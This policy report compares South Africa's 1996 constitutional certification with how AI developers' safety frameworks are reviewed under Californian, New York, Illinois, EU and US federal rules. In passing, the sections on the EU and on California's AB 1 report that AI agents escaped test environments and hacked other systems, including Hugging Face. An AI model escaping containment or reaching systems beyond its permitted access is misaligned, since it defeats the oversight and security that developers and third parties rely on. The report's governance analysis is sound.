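# Certifying AI Developers' Safety Frameworks Before Release: What South Africa's 1996 Constitutional Certification Can and Cannot Teach

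## Background: South Africa's certification and AI developers' safety frameworks

In 1996 South Africa's Constitutional Court had to certify the country's new constitution before it could take effect. Certification is a formal finding that all of a text's provisions comply with criteria fixed in advance. The criteria were 34 Constitutional Principles, which political parties had negotiated before South Africans elected the constitution's drafters. The Court refused to certify the first version but certified the second.

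Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now write safety frameworks, which are written policies on how they identify, test for and limit severe risks from those models. Legislators have begun to require these frameworks, and, as with South Africa's constitution, somebody has to decide whether each one is good enough. One way would be to follow the South African order: publish the criteria, let the developer write its own text, and have an independent reviewer compare the two before release.

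Nobody appears to have proposed this comparison in print, so this report presents it as original analysis. The word "constitution" has a separate use in AI, which *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) discusses at length. The developer Anthropic trains its models with a written set of principles, which the model uses during training to evaluate its own outputs. Such a document is meant to shape a model's answers, whereas a safety framework is meant to govern the company's conduct.

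### The deadlock and the settlement of 1993

Under apartheid, South Africa's system of enforced racial segregation, a white minority governed and the black majority had no vote for the national parliament. In February 1990 the government announced that it would negotiate with the liberation movements, and formal talks opened in December 1991. All the negotiating parties accepted that the country needed a new constitution, but they could not agree on who should write it.

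The African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, wanted an elected assembly to draft the constitution. None of the negotiators had been chosen in a free election, and the government, elected by a minority, had no better claim than the others to speak for the country. The governing National Party was prepared to give up power but feared what an elected majority would write if nothing constrained it. It proposed instead that the parties negotiate the constitution by consensus and then hold a referendum. Both positions had merit. A constitution written by unelected negotiators would have lacked a mandate from the people it governed, but the minority parties had reason to hold on to power if the majority could write whatever it wanted.

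The talks broke down after May 1992, partly over the size of the majority needed to adopt the constitution. The National Party wanted 75 percent, which would in effect have given it a veto. When the parties came back in April 1993, a committee of the new negotiating forum proposed a protection that did not depend on counting votes. The negotiators would agree on principles that the elected drafters would have to respect. South African History Online, a public history archive, describes the principles as a middle road between the view that the negotiators had no proper mandate and the fear that a dominant party would write whatever it liked.

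The parties concluded the settlement in November 1993. An interim Constitution, in force from 27 April 1994, would govern the country during the transition. The two elected houses of Parliament would sit together as the Constitutional Assembly and draft the final constitution within two years. The text would have to comply with the Constitutional Principles, which covered matters from multi-party democracy to the powers of the provinces, and a new Constitutional Court would decide whether it did. The preamble to the South African government's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, Act 200 of 1993* (1993) calls the principles a "solemn pact".

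This two-stage design separated agreeing on the constitution's limits from writing its text, which the parties had been trying to do at once. Unelected negotiators could legitimately bargain over the limits because each spoke only for its own constituency, and an Assembly with an electoral mandate would write the text. But the National Party had to give up its monopoly of power before it could find out whether the new majority would keep to the principles. A promise alone would have given it little security. Because an independent court had to check the Assembly's text before it became law, the outgoing government did not have to rely on its successors' goodwill.

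The practice of agreeing on principles before drafting a constitution is older than South Africa's use of it. Jawaharlal Nehru put a resolution of objectives before India's Constituent Assembly in December 1946, and the parties to Namibia's independence settlement agreed on principles years before an assembly began drafting there in 1989. *The Impact of Guiding Principles on Constitution Making* (Zulueta-Fülscher and Noël, 2025) counts 49 new constitutions worldwide between 2000 and 2023 and finds that principles guided the making of 19 of them to some extent. According to the paper, principles that opponents have negotiated can reassure minorities and draw them into the process, but are often difficult to enforce. South Africa addressed this difficulty in an unprecedented way, by giving a court the power to stop the constitution from taking effect.

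### The certification rule and the events of 1996

Under section 71(2) of the interim Constitution, no part of the new constitution would have legal force until the Constitutional Court had certified that every provision complied with the Constitutional Principles.

Because section 71(2) required all the provisions to comply with the principles, a single failing provision was enough to hold up the entire document, however good the rest was. The text also could not take effect until the judges had finished their review. In ordinary constitutional litigation, a law is already in force when someone it affects goes to court, so it may do some damage before the judges strike it down. The Court's task under section 71(2) was narrow. According to the summary of the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Certification of the Constitution of the Republic of South Africa 1996* (1996), the Court had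 to determine whether the text satisfied every requirement of the principles and whether any provision conflicted with them, and its powers went no further.

The Assembly adopted what the Court called the new text on 8 May 1996, with about 86 percent of its members in favour. According to the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Writing the final Constitution*, the ANC and the National Party had finished the document only the night before, after months of deadlock. The Court heard argument in July and refused certification on 6 September because several provisions, including those on constitutional amendment and provincial powers, fell short of the principles. It gave its reasons and returned the text to the Assembly, a step known as referral back. On 11 October the Assembly approved an amended text with one vote against. The Court heard objections to this version in November and certified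 it on 4 December in its *Certification of the Amended Text of the Constitution of the Republic* (1996). President Nelson Mandela signed the Constitution on 10 December, and it came into force on 4 February 1997. In a note at the front of the published Constitution, the Constitutional Assembly (1996) told readers that the Court's judgment had sent the text back for reconsideration.

The process took thirty weeks from first adoption to certificate. The Court spent about four months reviewing the first text, the Assembly spent five weeks revising it, and the Court spent just under eight weeks reviewing the second text. South Africa could take this long because the interim Constitution stayed in force until the final one replaced it. Anyone who wants to copy the procedure elsewhere has to ask what rules would apply during the review.

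### What a safety framework contains

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) defines safety frameworks as corporate policies that outline risk management practices and justify how those practices keep risk acceptable. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework, but their components are much the same.

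A framework usually begins with the kinds of severe harm the company is concerned about, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. For each, the company sets a threshold, a level of capability or risk beyond which it would consider the model too dangerous without further protection. It describes the tests it will use to measure how close a model is to that threshold. Then it lists safeguards. Some protect the model against theft, chiefly by securing its weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), while others limit what users can do with it, for instance by filtering requests and monitoring use. Decision rules set out which safeguards the company must apply given the test results, and may include a commitment to pause development or deployment if the safeguards are not ready. Governance provisions specify who makes these decisions and who verifies that the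 company has followed them.

Decision rules are the central part of a safety framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, each rule should pair a measurable indicator of risk with a measurable indicator of control. For example, a company might write that if a model gives untrained people substantial help towards a biological weapon, its filters must stop nearly all such requests under determined attack before the model goes on sale. Here the risk indicator is how much the model helps, and the control indicator is the share of requests the filters stop. The company should also explain why meeting the control requirement keeps the remaining risk below the maximum it is willing to accept, and it should state that maximum openly, as a probability and a severity of harm. A reviewer can check from the document alone whether both indicators are present, whether anyone could measure them, and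 whether there is an argument connecting them.

Frameworks also have to cover capabilities that no model yet has. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with older high-risk industries, where safety practice grew by learning from accidents, and point out that some harms from AI could be irreversible or worldwide. If they are right, the first accident may do too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn. This is the best reason to check a framework before it takes effect. Most law corrects most corporate policies only after they fail, which is sensible for ordinary risks.

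### From voluntary policies to legal duties

The practice is recent. *Published company policies*, an index kept by METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, dates the first version of Anthropic's policy to September 2023. According to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, the government encouraged frontier developers to publish details of their safety policies before its international AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023.

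At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, made written commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes that others joined later. The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the following summit, in France. They also agreed to set thresholds at which such risks would be intolerable, to explain how they would stay within them, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

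The Seoul commitments resemble the 1993 settlement's principles, but with no court to check the resulting texts against them. The companies publicly agreed in advance to some general requirements for the framework each would write, and no one had the power to reject the result. On outside scrutiny, the signatories promised only to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics or the public take part in assessing their frameworks, so a company with no outside participation could keep that promise by saying so.

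Even so, compliance was partial. *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025), a notice from the regulatory news service MLex, relayed the International AI Safety Report's finding that the number of companies with frameworks had more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve. Stelling and colleagues also counted twelve at the end of that year. Unless that count missed some, at least four of the sixteen original signatories had not published a framework about ten months after the French summit.

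By then the European Union and California had written frameworks into law. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the nonprofit grades leading developers, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as the compliance deadlines approached. It also finds that the frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Legal pressure can therefore lengthen a framework without making it more binding, as one might expect if no reviewer has to approve the text.

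Frameworks also change quickly. METR's index lists version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy in February 2026, two more versions in April and another in May. Version 3.4 has since followed. Some of these revisions may have been slight, and the Seoul commitments allow a company's approach to evolve if it explains the changes in public. Still, a reviewer who took as long over version 3.0 as the Constitutional Court took over the new text would have ruled on a document that the company had already replaced. Because developers expect to revise their frameworks, while constitutions are meant to last, a certification procedure for frameworks would need either a much faster reviewer or a rule about which amendments require a fresh review.

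### Reviewing a text and evaluating a model

A review of a safety framework compares the document with criteria published in advance, while a model evaluation tests a system to find out what it can do and how it behaves. Stelling and colleagues did a framework review, scoring twelve documents and testing no models. They acknowledge that what a company has documented may not match what it does.

The Seoul commitments' clause on outside involvement distinguishes between the risks of the models, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it. A company might publish an excellent framework and ignore it, or have a poor framework but, for now, a harmless model. A reviewer who certifies the framework's text therefore establishes nothing about the models' risks or the company's adherence.

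The Constitutional Court reviewed the Constitution's text without trying to predict whether future governments would obey it. It had less need to predict this because people could go to court to enforce the Constitution once it was in force. A safety framework has no such legal force by itself, and it only describes how a company intends to treat a model, which may do harm however the framework is written. Certifying a framework would therefore settle less than certifying the Constitution did, unless the law also required the developer to follow the framework and gave someone the means to check whether it had.

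"Before release" is ambiguous for much the same reason. It may mean before a company starts operating under a new version of its framework, or before it ships a model to customers. This ambiguity does not arise for a constitution, because the text is the only thing to release. For a developer, the two dates may be many months apart. One version of a framework can cover several models, so a reviewer may have approved it long before the most dangerous of them exists. A company may also rewrite its framework just before a launch, and a review tied to the launch would then happen when commercial pressure to approve is greatest. A legislature could link the two releases by forbidding developers to ship any model except under a version that the reviewer has certified, which would be the nearest equivalent of section 71(2).

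Even a review at release can come too late, because developers use models inside the company before they sell them. Stelling and colleagues note that California's law requires frameworks to cover this internal use. The Seoul signatories also agreed to assess risks before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. A reviewer who waits for the public launch has no say over that earlier period. Checking the framework before it takes effect at least lets the reviewer ask what the company has committed to do during that time.

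## How safety frameworks are reviewed today

Frontier developers in the United States and the European Union can put a new safety framework into effect without anyone's approval. Where the law requires a framework, the developer writes and adopts it, then publishes it or sends it to a regulator, and any official objection comes after that.

California legislated first, with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Levi, Ridgway and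 colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. In Europe, the AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on the makers of the most capable models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet those duties, and its Safety and Security chapter calls for a framework.

The main duties in the three state laws apply only to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

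| Regime | What the developer publishes or files | Who reads the framework | Against what | Approval needed first? | If it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Framework on its website; a report with each new model; summaries of internal-use risks to the Office of Emergency Services | No official has the task; the Attorney General may sue | Ten topics the framework must describe | No | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
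| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California, with the summaries going to a new state office; also a disclosure statement on ownership and contacts | No official has the task, but the office may make rules requiring developers to send frameworks in | The same ten topics, "in detail" | Not for the framework; the disclosure statement must be on file | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation |
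| Illinois (disclosure from 2027, framework and audit from 2028) | As in New York, plus a yearly audit report | A private auditor whom the developer hires | The ten topics and the company's adherence to its own framework | Not for the framework; the disclosure statement must be on file | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (enforceable since August 2026) | For companies that sign the Code, the full framework and a report on each model | The European Commission's AI Office | The Act's duties on systemic risk, which the Code spells out | No | Orders to correct, restrict or withdraw a model; fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

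In December 2026, only the Californian and European duties to have a framework were in effect. Under the enacted text, the Illinois duty begins on 1 January 2028, together with the audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, a newsletter item from when the bill passed, gives an earlier date, January 2027, for the start of most of the law.

### The state laws

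The ten topics are the state laws' published criteria. Most match the usual components of a framework, and the rest include how a developer uses outside assessors, responds to safety incidents and incorporates national and international standards. A reviewer could check a document against this list in a day, because each item requires only a description.

The thresholds a developer describes can be very permissive, though. California's Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. But the Act doesn't limit how much of this risk a developer may accept.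 A company could set its thresholds so high that no foreseeable model would reach them and still have described how it sets them. The Attorney General might argue that such a document is not "compliant", the word used in the penalty clause, but little in the statute would support that argument.

The laws get most of their force from a different provision, which requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. In all three states, the attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not, which makes a voluntary corporate policy enforceable. But each specific promise gives the company another way to break the law, so a cautious legal department will prefer vague ones, and there is no reviewer to reject a vague framework. The company can also change its promises without anyone having to accept its justification. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and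 the justification, so a weaker framework may operate for a month before outsiders see it.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives companies' summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. It must also review the reports it receives of critical safety incidents, but it has no duty to review frameworks. The Attorney General can sue over a defective framework, but only if somebody has read it and noticed the defect. A large developer by definition has annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

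*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the thinking behind SB 53. It argues that because AI changes so quickly, early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while delay may leave society exposed to serious harm. The law therefore relies on companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and on public bodies to verify their claims. Legislators can then use what they learn to write better rules.

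This is a reasonable case for not fixing detailed criteria in 2025, but SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. The state sees summaries written by the companies, and the Act gives it no right to test a model or demand the documents behind a summary. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, and they list how detailed frameworks should be among the choices still to be made. Meanwhile, other legislatures are copying the design. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds an emerging consensus on implementing and publishing frameworks, and cites a Michigan bill as one example.

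New York's law is a little more demanding than California's. Frameworks in both states must cover the same topics, but a Californian framework describes how the developer "approaches" each one, while a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, treats the two states' framework requirements as identical, but a reviewer could use New York's wording to reject a page of generalities. New York may eventually have such a reviewer, because the Act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services and invites it to consider rules requiring developers to submit their frameworks.

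The New York State Senate text also contains a rule similar in form to section 71(2) of South Africa's interim Constitution. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the items listed for that statement are the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, so a company could provide them all without mentioning risk. The office may ask for more, which could turn the statement into a safety filing. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day. Illinois will apply almost the same rule from January 2027.

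Illinois goes further with its audit. Each year, a large developer must hire a third party to check its compliance with the Act's entire section on frameworks. That section requires the company to write a framework and follow it, so the auditor has to examine both the text and the company's conduct. The Illinois General Assembly required auditors to have experience with specialists in frontier-model safety, barred the auditor and the company from holding a financial interest in each other, and forbade payments that depend on the result. The auditor may read unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act, but the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

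The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor signs it to certify the results. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a redacted copy and sends the same copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General.

The signed report is the closest thing in the state laws to a certificate, but it arrives after the framework has taken effect, perhaps by many months. Its test is also looser than South Africa's, where one failing provision was enough to hold up the text. An adverse report has no automatic consequence. A company that does badly in its audit faces a penalty only if the Attorney General sues over the underlying violations, though the Act does penalise a company for failing to have an audit. According to MultiState, the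 delay until 2028 gives the field roughly a year and a half to build the auditing expertise the law will require.

### The European Union

In the European Union, an official body does receive the full framework. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold, poses systemic risk. The model's provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice. One that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

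A signatory gives the AI Office unredacted access to its framework and every update within five business days of confirming each. The Code also requires more substance than the American lists do. The company has to define tiers of systemic risk, explain how it will decide whether a model's risk is acceptable, and commit not to proceed with a model whose risk it finds unacceptable. It then writes a report for each model justifying its decision, which it normally has to submit by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office can therefore compare a company's rule with how the company applied it.

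The timing still differs from certification. A company may have been operating under its framework for several days before the AI Office first reads it, and neither the Act nor the Code requires the company to delay a release until the Office responds. The Office does not have to respond at all, so a company that hears nothing cannot tell whether the Office approves of the framework or has not finished reading it.

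The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to correct a breach. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or require the company to withdraw it. These powers are far stronger than a state attorney general's claim for a penalty, but the Commission decides whether to use them.

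Reuters, relaying a Bloomberg report, wrote on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), the Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models. The article also says some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could read a company's promises about internal testing in its framework but could not enforce them until a model reached the market.

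### Federal control without published rules

The US federal government has no law on safety frameworks, but it has intervened directly in the release of models. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409. As Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, explains, the order instructs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. They must then design a framework through which developers may voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for the scheme. A developer that takes part would give the government access to the model up to 30 days before release. ("Framework" here means the government's procedure, not a company's safety policy.)

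NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that, under section 3(c), nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of AI models. The article nevertheless treats the benchmark as groundwork for a mandatory system, because any such system would need a way to measure when a model has become dangerous.

Events soon made the disclaimer out of date. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which limit foreigners' access to sensitive technology, against Anthropic's two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both models and restored them on 1 July. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed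 on 26 June that, under government pressure, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted entities.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The description fits because, after June 2026, any developer planning a major release knew that the government could use existing powers to stop or narrow it. Asking first became prudent even though no statute required it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, had predicted an involuntary preapproval system when Trump signed the order, and by 26 June treated the two episodes as proof. Two interventions in one month are a small sample, but they involved two of the leading developers, and others could hardly ignore them.

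Developers could not know how to pass. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finalised its framework in early August but declined to make it public. Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers and who has access to it. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, told Politico that the approach was an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" and blamed a lack of preparation and expert staff, according to PYMNTS. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* also describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the administration prefers to govern through this kind of broad executive discretion, so the order changed less than many commentators thought.

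A published test of hacking ability could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well on it, so there is a case for some secrecy. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish which models the test covers, what result causes concern, how long a decision takes and how a company can contest the decision. South Africa's Constitutional Assembly had the equivalent information before it began drafting. Without this information, a developer cannot design its model or its safeguards to meet the standard, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats competitors alike.

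### Bills and drafts in December 2026

California may be the first state to revise its own law. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises a state report, published in November 2026, recommending new legislation. Under its recommendations, the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards for all AI developers, and independent testers would verify compliance throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The governor has already signed two related bills, SB 813, on independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors.

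On 7 December Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the bill that would put much of this into law. Her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met SB 53's threshold for reporting. Her main example is an attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The doubt comes from SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury, and the other grounds require either harm from a catastrophic risk or deception by the model that materially increases such a risk. A break-in that injures nobody can easily fall outside the definition.

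AB 1 would cover such incidents and require developers to report them within 24 hours. Developers would also have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before releasing it, which would close part of the gap left by a review at public launch. State-assigned evaluators would work inside the largest companies. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) adds that the Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), a commentary on the bill's text, notes that AB 1 would lower the threshold for a frontier model to 10²⁵ operations, the figure in the EU's Act, and strongly endorses the bill provided legislators fix its technical problems.

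Even so, Bauer-Kahan's summary includes no step at which the state approves a framework. Under AB 1, a developer could go ahead unless the state intervened. A companion bill, SB 27, would instead address the pace of development. According to Newsweek, it would let the state limit the computing power companies use for frontier research and delay their internal use of models that automate such research. In early December, both bills had only just entered the legislature.

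Congress is considering several proposals, but none is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator could block models without fixed criteria for doing so. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

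Anthropic has circulated a draft of its own, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The burden of proof would therefore fall on the government, not on the developer as in certification, and a model would stay available until the government had satisfied a judge. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic has promised to rewrite that wording.

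Whether states or the federal government will regulate is as unsettled as the rules. Newsweek describes another discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would bar states from regulating model development for three years. Nobody had introduced it by early December. Any federal bill that has not passed will lapse when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and a sponsor would have to reintroduce it.

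### The nearest equivalent to certification

Among the laws in force, the European system comes closest to certification. It has public criteria, a public body that receives the whole framework, and a power to keep a model off the market, but it does not require that body to approve or reject the framework. To turn the system into certification, legislators would have to forbid companies to rely on a new framework until the AI Office had ruled on it. They would also have to give the Office a deadline, since a slow review could otherwise hold up an entire industry.

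Illinois will require an auditor to sign a finding, but developers won't need a favourable one to deploy a model. If legislators made it a condition of deployment, the audit would work much like a certificate. They would then have to consider whether a company should choose and pay the auditor who can block its product. New York already makes deployment conditional on a filing, so it would only need to add the framework to that filing and have someone judge it. California's current law is further from certification because it doesn't assign anyone to read the framework.

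Of these authorities, only the federal government has held back a frontier model's release, and it did so without published criteria. The MONITOR Act would write prior approval into law, but the approval would cover the model rather than the company's framework. A developer could therefore win approval for one model while its policy for the next remained weak.

None of the laws in force provides for referral back, in which a reviewer must return a deficient framework with reasons and then examine the corrected version before it takes effect. A regulator can fine a company or restrict its model, and an Illinois auditor can recommend improvements.

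## Who sets the criteria, and how they are written

A reviewer can refuse a text only for failing a criterion, so the people who write the criteria largely decide what the reviewer can refuse. In South Africa, the criteria were the 34 Constitutional Principles in Schedule 4 of the interim Constitution.

### What the principles required

The Constitutional Court noted in its first judgment that the 34 numbered principles contain many more than 34 requirements. Principle XXI alone sets eight rules for dividing powers between the national and provincial governments, and Principle XXX covers the public service, including its impartiality and its members' pensions. Twelve of the 34 principles concern the levels of government and their powers or money, which suggests how much some negotiators feared a strong central state.

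Many of the principles prescribe structures. Principle VI, for example, divides state power among lawmakers, the executive and the courts, and requires "appropriate checks and balances". It is easy to see whether a draft has three branches of government, but deciding whether the checks between them are appropriate takes judgement.

Principle II entitles everyone to "all universally accepted fundamental rights, freedoms and civil liberties", which courts must be able to enforce. It doesn't list these rights, so a reviewer has to look outside the document to find out which rights other countries accept.

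Principle XVIII.2 is a comparative criterion. It required that the provinces' powers in the final constitution not be "substantially less than or substantially inferior to" their powers in the interim one. To apply it, a reviewer must compare the two constitutions and weigh the powers the provinces gained against those they lost.

Two principles had an expiry date. One of them, Principle XXXII, required the national executive to keep substantially the same form as in the interim Constitution until 30 April 1999. That form involved sharing power. According to the text published by the South African government, any party with at least 80 seats in the National Assembly could choose a deputy president.

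Criteria for safety frameworks could take all these forms. A structural criterion might require a named officer with the power to stop a release, and a protective one might forbid the company to dismiss employees who report dangers. A comparative criterion could require that no version of a framework be substantially weaker than the last. Legislators could also impose strict security rules until a set date and then decide whether to renew them. The American state laws use little of this range, since their ten topics call only for descriptions.

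### Who wrote the principles

Twenty-six parties and organisations met at Kempton Park, near Johannesburg, in April 1993. According to the Constitutional Court Trust's *The Multiparty Negotiating Process (1993)*, each had two delegates and two advisers on the Negotiating Council, the main decision-making body. Seven technical committees prepared documents for the Council, and the one on constitutional issues drafted the principles that became the criteria for certification. One of its members, Arthur Chaskalson, was President of the Constitutional Court by 1996 and presided over the judges who applied those criteria.

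The committee's members drafted text, but the Council decided whether to accept it. In its first report, the Technical Committee on Constitutional Issues (1993) recorded that it had been instructed not to negotiate. Papers of the Multi-Party Negotiating Process (1993) describe how the Council discussed a committee's document and sent it back for more work, repeating this until it agreed on a final version. On 30 June 1993, for example, the Council accepted a report containing draft principles but returned four passages to the Technical Committee on Constitutional Issues and amended six others.

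The Technical Committee on Constitutional Issues had explained its approach in its second report, of 19 May. It wanted principles that would reassure people who feared a constitution written by the majority, without being so detailed that they did the elected drafters' work. The principles were to set limits rather than read like constitutional provisions, and to be clear enough for judges to apply. These aims conflict to some extent, because a more detailed principle reassures people more and is easier for judges to apply, but leaves the elected drafters less to decide.

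The hardest dispute was over whether South Africa should be a unitary or a federal state. The Inkatha Freedom Party (1993), a Zulu-based party that wanted strong regions, insisted on settling this question before discussing any principles. The committee thought the labels unhelpful because federalism has no universally accepted definition, so it proposed that the parties discuss the separate issues behind them, such as how to change regional boundaries, how to share revenue and which law should prevail in a conflict. Several principles deal with these issues. People negotiating criteria for AI could get stuck on the word "safe" in the same way, and would do better to discuss thresholds, tests and who can stop a release.

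A later report shows how closely the drafters attended to single words. On 8 November 1993, the Technical Committee on Constitutional Issues presented a revised list with footnotes explaining its changes. Judges who had to be "competent" in the August draft now had to be "appropriately qualified". The committee also asked whether the division of powers should "promote" cultural diversity or merely "permit" it, and the final version uses "acknowledges". The general principle on amendments to the constitution required "special majorities" but never gave a number. The judges would have to decide what such phrases meant wherever the negotiators left them undefined.

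### Why the main parties accepted them

By mid-1993, the government and the ANC both accepted that an elected body should write the final constitution. The Concerned South Africans' Group, an alliance led by Inkatha, wanted the negotiators to write it themselves. The Peace Accords Matrix's *Constitutional Reform* describes the deal of 30 June as a compromise between these positions. The ANC got its elected drafters, and the government, which had less chance of controlling the drafting, got limits that it had helped to write and that a later majority could not remove.

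Inkatha and its allies walked out when the Council formally approved the first set of principles on 2 July. The Council adopted the finished principles on 17 November. The Constitutional Court Trust records that only the Pan Africanist Congress and the Afrikaner Volksunie voted against the interim Constitution, but some of the strongest opponents had already left the talks.

### Changing the principles

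Section 74 of the interim Constitution prohibited any amendment or repeal of the principles. The same prohibition covered Section 74 itself and the rules requiring the final text to comply with the principles and the Court to certify that it did. The Constitutional Assembly could change other parts of the drafting procedure by a two-thirds majority.

The principles also applied under the rules for breaking a deadlock. If two-thirds of the Assembly could not agree on a text, a simple majority could send one to a referendum, but only after the Court had certified it. If the voters rejected that text, the country would elect a new Assembly, and the same principles would bind its members.

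Before the interim Constitution took effect on 27 April 1994, however, the outgoing Parliament changed the principles twice. An annotated copy of the law, LegalB's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa Act, No. 200 of 1993* (1994), identifies the amending Acts. The first, dated 3 March, inserted Principle XVIII.2 (the comparative criterion) and a rule that provincial boundaries would stay the same. It also added Principle XXXIV to the existing 33, leaving room for communities with a common culture and language to seek self-determination.

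These changes were probably meant to bring the opponents back. Early in 1994 The Independent reported that Inkatha would not take part in the April election unless Parliament amended the constitution along lines proposed by the Freedom Alliance, the right-wing grouping it belonged to. The March amendments offered more security to the provinces and some hope to Afrikaners who wanted their own territory. Inkatha still held out until 19 April, when its leader, Mangosuthu Buthelezi, agreed with Nelson Mandela and President F. W. de Klerk in a signed document that Inkatha would join the election and the constitution would protect the Zulu king's position. The second amending Act, dated 26 April, added a clause on traditional monarchs to Principle XIII.

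The late changes widened the agreement but made the drafters' task harder. The August and November 1993 drafts contained no comparative criterion on provincial powers. One was added less than two months before the election, and the Assembly's first text later failed it. But the Assembly had notice of the criterion when its members began work, and nobody could add or remove a requirement after that.

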